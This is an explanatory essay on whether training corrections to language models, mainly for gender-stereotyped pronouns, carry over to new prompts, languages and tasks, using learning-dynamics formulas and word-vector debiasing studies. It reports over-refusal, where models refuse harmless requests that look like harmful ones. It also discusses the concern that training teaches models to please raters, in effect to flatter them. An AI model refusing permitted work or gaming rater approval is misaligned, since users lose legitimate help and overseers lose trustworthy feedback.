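# Do corrections to a language model's behaviour carry over to new contexts through its learned concepts?

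## The claim that one correction can change many answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn facts from text that people wrote, along with habits such as treating some jobs as women's work and others as men's. Developers correct unwanted behaviour by training the model further on a limited set of examples, but users then give it many prompts outside that set. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, do not yet know how far the correction carries over to those prompts.

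Suppose a user asks a model to continue "The nurse said that", and the model writes "she". Nothing in the sentence indicates the nurse's sex, so a rater (someone the developer pays to judge answers) prefers a version with "they". Training moves the model towards that version. The rater has not judged what the model writes about secretaries or surgeons, in bedtime stories or reference letters, or when given the same sentence in German. "Correction" here means training, or an edit to the model, that aims to change an unwanted behaviour seen on some prompts. "Transfer" means the correction's effect on other kinds of prompts.

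The habit is easy to find in models already trained to follow instructions. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, recorded the most likely pronoun for sixty occupations in ten such models. Nine models gave "she" for the nurse, six gave "she" for the secretary, and eight gave "he" for the surgeon. The smallest model, OLMo-2-1B, gave "he" for every occupation, and Qwen2.5-7B gave "she" only for the nurse. These results don't distinguish "he" at 51% from "he" at 99%, but they suggest that the nurse is an unusually strong case and that a fix for nurses could leave much of the habit unchanged for other occupations.

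### How a model gets from text to an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. It writes by choosing a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The model actually works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it stores a list of numbers, called the token embedding, that is the same in every sentence.

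The text then passes through many layers, and each layer mixes information from the surrounding tokens into each token's vector. The result is the token's representation. Course slides from UMass Amherst give the example of "bank". A reader who has seen "pond" earlier in the sentence knows that the bank is a strip of land, and a transformer, the standard design for language models, builds the same information into its representation of the word. Likewise, "nurse" has one token embedding, but its representation is different after "he had worked the ward since six". Researchers often find that a concept such as gender varies along one direction in the space of representations, called a concept direction. The difference between embeddings and representations matters for transfer between languages, because English "nurse" and the pieces of German "Krankenpfleger" have separate token embeddings.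 A correction can only carry over from English to German through later parts of the network that both languages use.

In the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token across billions of words of text. Developers call the result a base model. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The professor said that" followed by "he". A model trained on enough sentences like this may associate professors with male pronouns. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer requests. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about gravity.

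Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Preference training uses comparisons, in which a person or another model judges which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict those judgements, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. These stages produce the aligned model that the public uses.

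The reward model's training objective shows how little a comparison contains. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y₁* and a rejected answer *y₂*, the version in Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, minimises

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where *r* is the score that the reward model gives an answer and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. The formula has a place for which answer won and none for the reason. In the nurse case the rater may have meant "write 'they' for nurses", or "write 'they' when the text leaves a person's sex open", or "avoid stereotypes". One comparison fits all of these equally well, and they make very different predictions about surgeons and reference letters.

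### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting broad transfer is that the model will settle on something like the general reading, because it already has the general concept. Laid out as premises and a conclusion:

1. The model has a general concept, such as gender or stereotype, rather than a separate habit for each job.
2. Different prompts activate that concept: a sentence about a nurse, a letter for an engineer, a question in German.
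3. Training on some of these prompts changes how the concept affects the output.
4. So the change appears wherever the concept is active.

Each step could be wrong, and an experiment could show it. For example, the model might have no general concept and instead store its assumptions separately for each job, so that one set of numbers makes the model favour "she" for "nurse" and an unrelated set makes it favour "he" for "surgeon". If an experimenter deleted the numbers behind the nurse stereotype, the model would then still favour "he" for "surgeon" as strongly as before.

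If similar answers came from different processes inside the model, the prompts that produced them would not be activating the same concept. Trinley and colleagues found something close to this. They used short passages in which, say, a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she", and studied what determines the model's next pronoun for the technician. The pronoun the passage had given the technician, the most recent pronoun and the stereotype for the job all influenced it at once. A weighted mixture of the three closely reproduced the models' pronoun probabilities, with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 (1 is a perfect match), and the most recent pronoun and the stereotype contributed most. A model may therefore produce a wrong "she" by copying the most recent pronoun, and a correction that weakened the stereotype would not prevent that error. The internal directions for the stereotype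 and for the correct pronoun also overlapped, so weakening the first might well damage the second.

The step about training is the most contested. Training could add a narrow rule for prompts that look like tests of sexism without changing how the concept of gender affects other answers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *do language models have an issue with gender* takes roughly this view. It found that 16 models associated words for transgender and gender-diverse people with mental rather than physical illness, and concluded that the fixes for openly sexist answers "remain surface-level" while the underlying concept of gender stays binary. These associations show that some bias survived training. Training may still have changed part of the concept, because a model's choice of pronoun for a nurse may not depend on the same part as its association between identity and illness.

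A concept can also be present in a model without causing the behaviour in question. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked models for bedtime stories for a son or a daughter. In one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, they could read the child's gender from the representations. They then swapped in the representation from the opposite prompt. This changed the stories' wording no more than a random change of the same size did, with no reliable difference in any of twelve comparisons. The swap covered only the last token of the prompt, at three layers, so gender may have influenced the stories by another route.

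*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a case that counts against this claim. Claude 3 Sonnet, an old Anthropic model, gave five completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and", three with "she" and two with "he". The researchers then raised one internal feature, which they had labelled gender bias awareness, to five times its normal maximum. The model now answered that the sentence typically takes a feminine pronoun, used "she" in its examples and explained the stereotype behind them. A concept can therefore govern an answer, but strengthening the concept of bias did not make the model use "she" less, so it is not safe to assume which way a change will push the answer.

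A prompt on which the concept is demonstrably active but the correction has no effect would count against this conclusion. If the conclusion holds, a correction can also change answers that were already right. Gender is part of the meaning of "queen" (definitional gender) but only an association of "nurse" (stereotypical gender). If training has weakened the model's use of gender in general, the output "The queen said that they" would count as a success under the argument, even though it is otherwise a mistake.

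### How far is far?

A correction can carry over to anything from a rephrased sentence to a different kind of work. The studies of transfer cover six distances between the corrected case and the new one, and the nurse example can illustrate each of them.

| Distance | Example, after a correction on "The nurse said that" |
|---|---|
| New wording | "I asked the nurse a question, and" |
| New occupation | A secretary or a surgeon |
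| New task format | A bedtime story, a reference letter, a guess at a patient's sex |
| New language | The same sentence in German |
| New social category | Assumptions about ethnicity, religion or age |
| From conversation to acting with tools | A program that searches applications and shortlists nurses |

Kinds of new context can't be strictly ranked by their distance from the original correction. A new language may be closer than a new format if the model handles both languages with the same internal mechanisms.

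The bias a test finds depends heavily on its format. Muthukumarana and colleagues cite earlier work that found no significant correlation between standard short tests of bias and bias in longer, realistic tasks. In their own corpus of 62,873 stories from 16 models, stories for sons had 8.5% more words of agency (assertiveness, achievement) and 6.7% fewer words of communion (warmth, care) than stories for daughters. These gaps are modest, but the balance between agency and communion leaned the same way in all 15 models with enough data, though in one the difference was too small to tell from chance. Other formats bring out much cruder patterns. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning by Large Language Models* (2026), four chatbots guessed a patient's sex from a case description, and they guessed male for every cardiology patient and female for every psychiatry patient.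 In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a model asked to continue a story from "the nurse and his partner" sometimes introduced a new man as the hero and made the nurse a woman he meets.

Gender stereotypes in reference letters and similar writing by language models may have weakened since 2023. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) summarises a 2023 finding that ChatGPT and a smaller model, Alpaca, tended to call female candidates kind and male candidates expert in reference letters. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) measured the share of sentences with agentic language in essays that a model wrote from biographies. Under a neutral prompt, the share was 0.610 for men and 0.591 for women. Under a prompt that invited bias, it fell to 0.288 for women and rose slightly to 0.631 for men. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) found no broad gender difference in agentic or communal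 words in German résumés. Corrections may have reduced the stereotype in this kind of writing while leaving models able to produce it when asked. It is also possible that essays and résumés never elicited the stereotype as strongly as letters did. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right from finished models, because they do not know what the developer corrected and have no copy from before the correction.

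Changing the language changes what the test measures. German articles and nouns usually mark gender, so a German sentence about a nurse seldom leaves the nurse's gender open, whereas the English one does. *GRUFF* (2026) therefore measures how far a model's usual pronoun for an occupation overrides the gender that the grammar already marks.

Tool use takes the model outside conversation. Jurafsky and Martin describe an agent as a language model that can call other programs, such as a search engine or a calendar, by generating the calls as part of its output. By the four-step argument, a correction should affect these calls too, provided the concept is active while the agent sorts applications. The output in that case is a ranking or a database query, which contains no pronoun for a rater to object to.

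### InstructGPT and an unexplained result

Much of the optimism about transfer goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 and described in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank model outputs. They used about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning on the written answers, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Over 96% of the data was English. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time.

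The model also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code, both of which were rare in its training data. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Ouyang and colleagues considered this important because it is too expensive to have people supervise a model on every task it will perform. The evidence was weak, because they picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour, did not count successes, and noted that the model often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. Later experiments have measured transfer between languages properly.

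The same training had no clear effect on stereotypes. The team tested this with two sets of paired sentences, Winogender, which varies the pronoun in sentences about occupations, and CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one. A model without bias should find both sentences in a pair equally likely. InstructGPT came no closer to this than GPT-3, and it moved further away when instructed to be respectful. The measure may partly explain this, because it counts any confident choice as bias and the trained models seemed more confident in general. The training also wasn't designed to correct the pronoun a model uses for a nurse. Raters were asked whether an answer denigrated a protected class, and calling a nurse "she" hardly does. The result is good evidence that general preference training does not remove stereotypes as a by-product, but weaker evidence about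 what a correction aimed at gender would do. Three years later, *Aligning to What* (2025) applied three methods of preference training to Llama 3 8B and judged them inadequate for covert bias, the kind that appears in a model's associations rather than its stated opinions.

The French frog example remained unexplained. Jan Leike, who had co-led the InstructGPT project, wrote on Twitter that the models had generalised to other languages after training almost entirely on English, and added, "We still don't know why." Some who replied thought there was little to explain. They argued that a model that can already translate presumably uses some of the same machinery for several languages, so training that changes this machinery in English also changes how the model responds in French. Others answered that people can expect a result without understanding it, as they expected lightning to start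 fires long before anyone knew what fire was. An explanation would have to show how an update computed from an English sentence changes the probabilities of the words in a French one.

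## Theory: how training on one prompt changes answers to another

A language model uses the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for every prompt, so a training step on one prompt can change the answer to another. The size and direction of the change depend on how the model represents the two prompts. This relationship is simplest in the last layer of the network.

### One step in the last layer

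The last layer scores each token by taking the dot product of the prompt's representation, *h*, and a list of weights for that token, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose for simplicity that only "she" and "he" are possible. The margin for "she", which is its score minus the score of "he", is then *w·h*, where *w* is the weights of "she" minus the weights of "he". A margin of 0 makes the two pronouns equally likely, and a margin of 2 gives "she" a probability of 88%.

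Now train on one prompt, *u*, to lower the margin. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the margin. The effect of each weight is the matching coordinate of *h*ᵤ, so a step of size η gives

*w*(new) = *w* − η *h*ᵤ.

For any other prompt *o*, the margin changes by

Δ(*w·h*ₒ) = −η (*h*ᵤ · *h*ₒ).

When training lowers the margin on one prompt, the margin on a new prompt changes in proportion to the dot product of the two prompts' representations. It falls if the representations point in similar directions, rises if they point in opposite directions, and does not change if they are orthogonal.

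In a toy example, a model's representations have three coordinates: gender association (positive for women, negative for men), medical topic and quiz format. A nurse in a quiz is (1, 0.5, 1). With a step size of 0.4, lowering "she" for this nurse subtracts (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) from *w*, and her margin falls by 0.4 × (1 + 0.25 + 1) = 0.9. The table shows the effects on other prompts of this step and of a paired correction that lowers "she" for the nurse and raises it for a surgeon.

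| Prompt | Representation | Nurse corrected alone | Nurse and surgeon corrected together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse in a quiz | (1, 0.5, 1) | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Surgeon in a quiz | (−1, 0.5, 1) | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Secretary in a story | (1, 0, 0) | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Quiz question about someone in a gender-neutral job | (0, 0, 1) | −0.4 | 0 |
| Prompt that barely activates gender | (0.1, 0, 0) | −0.04 | −0.08 |
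| Queen in a story | (1, 0, 0) | −0.4 | −0.8 |

Correcting the nurse prompt alone improves the answer for the secretary but moves the surgeon's margin the wrong way. The model already favours "he" for surgeons, so that margin should rise. The gender coordinate raises it by 0.4, but the medical topic and the quiz format, which the surgeon and nurse prompts share, lower it by 0.5. The training step also lowers "she" in a quiz question unrelated to stereotypes, by as much as it does for the secretary, so in effect the model has partly learned to write "she" less in quizzes.

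The paired correction avoids this. The nurse and surgeon examples have the same topic and format, so those contributions cancel and only the gender weight changes, by −0.8. The benefit to the secretary example doubles. Developers who want a correction to act on a concept should look for examples that differ only in that concept.

The paired correction barely changes the model's answer to a prompt that barely activates gender. This only partly explains why stereotypes survive in stories and letters. If the stereotype reaches the output through the gender coordinate, such a prompt produces little bias to begin with, and the correction reduces that bias by the same proportion as elsewhere. A large bias that survives the correction probably reaches the output through something other than that coordinate.

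The queen's margin falls as far as the secretary's, although "she" was right for the queen. The two have identical representations in this model, so no change to the last layer could separate them. If definitional gender had a fourth coordinate and the queen were (0, 0, 0, 1), the correction would not change her margin. If she were (1, 0, 0, 1), the correction would still lower it. A developer could protect the queen with an extra training example that raises "she" for her, but that example would also halve the secretary's correction, from −0.8 to −0.4.

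### The general formula

The example holds the representations fixed, whereas real training usually changes the earlier layers too. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived the corresponding formula for a whole network. They considered one training step on a prompt *x*ᵤ with target answer *y*ᵤ, and asked how the log-probabilities of the next token change for another prompt *x*ₒ. For a small step, the change is roughly the gradient of those log-probabilities (their sensitivity to each parameter) times the change in the parameters. Gradient descent sets the change in the parameters to −η times the gradient of the loss on *x*ᵤ. Both gradients pass through the scores that the network gives to tokens, and splitting them at that point with the chain rule gives

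Δ log π(· | *x*ₒ) ≈ −η *A*(*x*ₒ) *K*(*x*ₒ, *x*ᵤ) *G*(*x*ᵤ, *y*ᵤ),

where π stands for the model's probabilities. The leftover error grows with η², so it is negligible for small steps.

*G* is the error on the trained prompt, the model's probabilities minus the target. If the model gives "she" 88% and the target is an even split, the error is 0.38 for "she" and −0.38 for "he". The error shrinks to zero as the model reaches the target, and so does the push on every other prompt. Suppose the weights in the three-coordinate model start at (2, 0, 0), and training on the nurse alone continues until both pronouns are equally likely for the nurse. The secretary's margin falls only from 2 to about 1.1, so the model still gives "she" 75% for the secretary. Further training on the nurse won't change that, because the error on the nurse is already zero.

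*K*, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much the scores for the two prompts depend on the same parameters. It is calculated by multiplying the two prompts' score sensitivities to each parameter, then adding the products over all parameters. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, illustrates it with a small network that reads handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but hardly affected the output for a 0.

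*A* converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, and the size of those changes depends on how confident the model already was. Suppose a correction lowers the margin for "he" by 0.8 on two prompts. On the first, the probability of "he" falls from 51% to 32%, and the model's preferred pronoun flips. On the second, it falls only from 99% to 98%. If a test records only the most likely word, the same transfer can look like a success on the first prompt and a failure on the second.

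The last-layer result is one part of *K*. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits *K* into the dot product of the two final representations and a second part that comes from changes to earlier layers. In Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B, the final representations of different texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction. So even texts on unrelated subjects have representations with a large common part, which acts as the quiz format did in the worked example. Tomihari proves that if none of the dot products is negative, the last-layer part of a rewarded step raises the rewarded token more than any other token, whatever the context. If a correction is to affect answers about nurses and surgeons differently, the difference must come from the earlier layers, or from paired examples in which the common part cancels.

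*K* need not reflect similarity in meaning, either. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small models on various kinds of answer and tracked which other answers became more likely. By this measure, the answers written by ChatGPT were all very similar, however much their content differed. If a developer has another model write the corrected answers, some of the transfer may depend on that model's style.

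### Preference training

For direct preference optimisation, Ren and Sutherland's formula has one term for the preferred answer and one, with the opposite sign, for the rejected answer. Unlike the paired correction in the worked example, a comparison between "they" and "she" for the nurse uses only one prompt. The text before the pronoun is identical, so *K* at the pronoun is the same for both answers, and the medical topic and quiz format don't cancel. Cancelling them requires a second prompt, such as the surgeon's.

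Lowering an answer's probability also does not determine which answer will replace it. Ren and Sutherland prove that in a simple classifier, the lost probability goes largely to whichever other answer was already most likely. They saw the same pattern in language models. During preference training, the probability of every type of answer they tracked fell, including the preferred one, while that of the model's own most likely continuation rose quickly. A correction that mainly penalises "she" could therefore produce "he" if "he" was the next most likely answer.

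### Where the approximation holds

The formula describes one step, and fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. Adding up the steps is reliable only if *K* stays reasonably stable. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one prompt on others is stable, which is a weaker assumption than a constant *K*. In Ren's digit network, the size of *K* changed a lot during training, but the ranking of how strongly digits affected one another stayed fairly steady after the early stages.

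In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) tested the stricter assumption that *K* is constant. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small older model, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight tasks consistently behaved as the theory predicts. The approximation tended to work when the prompt turned the task into a natural blank to fill in, and it failed on a task whose prompt was only a colon. They attribute this to a pretrained model needing only a small change when it can already nearly do the task. Correcting a pronoun should be a favourable case by that reasoning, since any current model can already write "they".

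The linear approximation is also more accurate when the parameters stay close to their starting values. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters and proved a limit on how far the real model can depart from the approximation. RLHF usually penalises changes in the model's output probabilities instead, so their guarantee doesn't directly apply to it.

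Ren and Sutherland's derivation assumes that the training answers are fixed, but in RLHF the model generates them during training. Tomihari's version covers this case by averaging over the model's own answers, weighting each by its reward. An answer that the model never generates contributes nothing to this average, so if the model always writes "she" for the nurse, a reward for "they" can't take effect.

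The formula therefore predicts the direction of early changes well, but it is less reliable for predicting the outcome of a long training run.

### A test on refusals

Models trained to refuse harmful requests often also refuse harmless requests that resemble them. This is called over-refusal, and it is another example of the queen's problem. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used over-refusal to test the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then handled more than 90% of harmful prompts safely, and the smallest handled 75%. But the models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

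The researchers estimated *K* for the first token of the answer, using 25 prompts of each type. It was high between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes, and it stayed fairly stable throughout training, as the theory requires. Some of the effect also reached prompts that weren't look-alikes. Partway through training, the smallest model assigned a probability of about 10% to refusing a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

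Lu and colleagues also tested whether a high *K* causes over-refusal. Before the refusal training, they trained each model to push apart its middle-layer representations of 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes. They compared this with adding harmless look-alikes to the refusal training. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model answered on OR-Bench, a test set not used in training.

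| Model | Refusal training alone | With harmless look-alikes added | With representations separated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

Separating the representations lowered the share of harmful prompts handled safely by only one or two points in the larger models, and raised it from 72% to 81% in the smallest. This is good evidence that overlap inside the model causes a correction to spread too far, though it isn't a clean test of *K*. The researchers confirmed that *K* had fallen, but the harmless prompts in that check came from the set they had used to separate the representations. The extra training also changed the models in other ways. For example, Llama-3-8B's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 56% to 51%.

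Adding harmless examples helped only one of the three models on this test, which suggests that the paired correction may not always work. Pairing works well in the worked example because the nurse and the surgeon differ strongly on the gender coordinate. If a model represents two prompts almost identically, their contributions cancel almost completely, so training does little to teach the model to distinguish them.

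Lu and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the similarity between two prompts' middle-layer representations sets an upper limit on *K*. A correction therefore cannot transfer between prompts with separate representations, and it may still fail to transfer when the representations are similar. For the four-step argument, this means that finding one gender concept behind two prompts would show only that a correction can carry over between them.

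### Does training attach to the right concept?

The main objection to the argument is that, even if the model has a concept of good behaviour, training will not teach it to act on that concept. A close substitute, such as "what raters approve of", fits the training examples just as well, and fits them better where raters make mistakes.

The last-layer arithmetic shows how this could happen. Give each answer two coordinates, one for whether it is good (1 or −1) and one for whether raters approve of it (1 or −1). Training raises the scores of ten approved answers, with a step size of 0.4 for each. If all ten are good, the weight on each coordinate rises by 4. For a good answer that raters would dislike, (1, −1), the two changes cancel, so its score stays the same. If one of the ten approved answers is bad, the weight on goodness rises by only 3.2 while the weight on approval still rises by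 4, so the score of the good but unpopular answer falls by 0.8.

The result depends on how strongly the model represents each concept. If goodness takes the values 2 and −2 instead, with the same one mistake in ten, the score of the good but unpopular answer rises by 8.8. Long training can undo this advantage. As the model learns the nine good answers, their errors shrink, and the bad answer supplies a growing share of the remaining push. Ren observed a similar pattern in a small network trained on data with some wrong labels. Its prediction for a mislabelled example first moved towards the correct answer because of similar examples, then turned towards the wrong label.

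This objection belongs to a wider dispute about whether alignment generalises as well as capability. Fine-tuned models usually stay competent well outside their training data, and optimists expect good conduct to carry over in the same way. Sceptics reply that almost any task rewards general skill, so even badly designed training can make a model more capable, whereas only carefully chosen feedback rewards good values. They add that errors of skill tend to show up. For example, a model that has learned a faulty shortcut in arithmetic will write programs that fail, and it can trace the fault. If it has learned to flatter people slightly, it gets no such signal, and any review of its own conduct relies on the values it already has.

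Sceptics compare this with human evolution. People try to calm their nerves before an exam because nerves get in the way of something they want, even though the same reaction once helped their ancestors survive. But they don't try to make their sexual desires serve reproduction again, even though contraception lets them have sex without reproducing.

In the formula, *K* does not depend on whether a training step concerns skill or good conduct, so a single step should carry over equally well in either case. The sceptics' argument is about *G*, because the world keeps supplying error signals about skill, while error signals about values stop when the developer's feedback stops. This is a reason to expect mistakes in values to last, but it doesn't show that a correction will stay confined to the prompts it was trained on.

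The best reply to the objection is that pretraining on human writing gives models strong, humanlike concepts, so further training is likely to affect the concept people had in mind. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, provide some support. They gave simple learning systems fixed judgements of how similar various actions are, then trained them on people's ratings of some of those actions for values such as honesty and fairness. Systems with more humanlike similarity judgements generalised better to new actions and chose fewer harmful ones while learning. In their mathematical model, misjudging how similar new cases are to the trained ones does more damage than misjudging how similar the trained cases are to each other by the same amount.

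Wynn and colleagues describe humanlike representations as helpful but not sufficient, and their experiment can't fully resolve the objection. The reward was people's own judgement, so by design, what people approved of was also what counted as good. The experiment shows that humanlike concepts help a model apply a lesson sensibly to new cases, but not which of two competing lessons it would learn.

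Developers can try to separate the two with paired examples, such as two answers that raters like equally, only one of which is honest. This requires a judge who is more reliable than the raters on at least those examples. For gender stereotypes, such a judge is fairly easy to find, because anyone can swap the nurse for a surgeon and check whether the model treats them alike. The objection is more serious for qualities such as honesty about difficult technical questions, where raters often can't tell which answer is better.

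If the answers to two prompts depend on the same parameters in similar ways, a small correction to one will change the other, whether or not anyone intended it. Broad transfer therefore needs no special explanation. This would account for the transfer in the French frog example, provided the two languages share machinery. But the worked example uses coordinates chosen by hand. Only measurements on real models can show whether they have anything like a single gender coordinate, how strongly different prompts activate it, and whether "queen" and "nurse" lie apart.

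## Studies of how models represent gender

The four-step argument starts from the premise that a model has a general concept of gender. Years before chatbots, researchers were looking for such a concept in word vectors. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents one word, like a token embedding. One widely used set came from word2vec, a program that learned 300 numbers for each word from the words near it in Google News articles.

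### A gender direction in word vectors

Differences between word vectors capture relations between words. The vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that this difference is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

They then looked for what gendered word pairs have in common by subtracting one word's vector from the other's in each of ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John. The ten differences weren't parallel, partly because some of the words have other uses, as in "man the station". But a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them, and the researchers treated this as the gender direction, *g*.

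A similar line, from "he" to "she", also sorted words outside the ten pairs. Among occupations, homemaker, nurse and receptionist were nearest the "she" end, and maestro and skipper were nearest the "he" end. So word vectors contain something like a general concept of gender.

This concept does not separate stereotypes from definitions, which is the same problem as the queen's in the worked example. Crowd workers suggested words gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". The researchers took the 100 most frequent suggestions of each kind and guessed each word's gender from whether its vector was closer to "she" or "he". They were right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones.

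Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from every word that they thought should be neutral. If *w* is a word's vector and both *w* and *g* have length 1, the part of *w* that lies along *g* is (*w·g*)*g*. The new vector is

*w*(new) = ( *w* − (*w·g*)*g* ) / ‖ *w* − (*w·g*)*g* ‖,

where the division restores the length to 1. For example, suppose the three coordinates are gender, care work and combat, and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting the gender part leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which rescales to (0, 1, 0). "Nurse" is now equally close to "he" and "she", provided those two words differ only in gender.

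To meet the last condition, the method also gives gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" the same values on everything except gender, and places them at equal distances on either side of zero on the gender direction. "Babysit" is then equally close to both. The drawback is that "grandfather" can also mean exempting someone from a new rule, and the adjustment removes that difference in meaning.

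The researchers needed a list of words, such as "queen", that should keep their gender. They picked 218 of the 26,377 words in their working vocabulary, using dictionary definitions and their own judgement. They then trained a linear classifier to recognise such words from their vectors and used it to extend the list to 6,449 of the full 3 million. The classifier was 95% accurate when words that are gendered by definition and all other words counted equally. So the vectors hold information that separates the two groups, but it lies along a different direction from *g*. This resembles the version of the worked example in which the queen was (1, 0, 0, 1) and the correction still lowered her margin.

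The 95% figure also overstates the classifier's reliability. Protected words make up under 1% of the vocabulary, so even a low error rate on neutral words produces many false alarms. The classifier's F-score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was only 0.63 out of 1.

The edit worked by the researchers' own measure. They used the vectors to generate 150 analogies to "she is to he". Most raters judged 19% of these to be stereotypes before the edit and 6% after it. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the edited ones with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word meaning hardly changed.

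### Recovering the bias after the edit

In the three-coordinate example, suppose "nanny" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "soldier" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Removing gender turns "nanny" into (0, 1, 0), which is identical to the new vector for "nurse", and "soldier" into (0, 0, 1). Nobody could now read gender from the first coordinate, but anyone who knows that nannies are stereotypically female could guess the same of nurses, because "nurse" is still grouped with "nanny" and apart from "soldier".

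In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found this pattern in real vectors. They tested the vectors from Bolukbasi and colleagues and GN-GloVe, a set trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate that users could then drop. In the first test, a program sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into two groups without gender labels. In the second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words labelled by whether they had originally leaned male or female, then used it to label 4,000 others. The third test counted how many of a profession's nearest neighbours were stereotypically male words and compared this with its original position on the gender direction. All three tests left out words that are gendered by definition.

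| Test | Bolukbasi and colleagues: before | After | GN-GloVe: ordinary version | Debiased version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping matches original gender (chance 50%) | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier is right on new words (chance 50%) | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between professions' neighbours and original bias | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Some of the surviving pattern is hardly bias. The words at the female extreme included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those at the male extreme included "rookie" and "training camp". Words about clothes and words about sport would form separate groups even if none of the articles' writers held stereotypes. The result for professions is harder to explain without bias, although jobs also group by subject. After the edit, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still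 close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Bolukbasi and colleagues had also seen this kind of association, which they called indirect bias. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". They removed *g* from "receptionist" and "softball", measured how far the similarity fell, and calculated that gender accounted for 67% of the original similarity. This calculation counts only gender information along *g*, so it misses what Gonen and Goldberg found elsewhere in the vectors.

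Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it. They worried more about programs that sort job applications than about pronouns. Such a program could learn to favour men from stereotypically male words in past applications, without using the gender direction. A correction that changed only this direction could therefore stop a model from writing "she" for a nurse but leave its shortlist of job applicants just as biased.

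### The linear representation hypothesis

Results about fixed word vectors may not apply to a language model's representations, which depend on context. Many researchers nevertheless expect language models to represent concepts as directions too, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. People have used that name for at least three claims. One is that differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" point in the same direction. Another is that a linear formula can read a concept from a representation. The third is that adding a vector to a representation changes the concept and nothing else.

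Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made these claims precise for the last layer and showed how they are related. In that layer, the probability that token *y* follows text *x* is

P(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp( *h*(*x*) · γ(*y*) ),

where *h*(*x*) is the final representation of the text and γ(*y*) is the token's list of weights. By their definition, the model represents male-to-female linearly if there is one direction, *d*, such that

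γ("queen") − γ("king") = α *d*, with α > 0,

and the same holds for every other pair of words that differ only in gender. The size of α may vary from pair to pair, but *d* may not.

The second claim follows directly. Taking logarithms of the probabilities gives

log [ P("queen" | *x*) / P("king" | *x*) ] = *h*(*x*) · ( γ("queen") − γ("king") ) = α *h*(*x*) · *d*,

so the same direction reads gender from the text whichever pair of words the model is choosing between.

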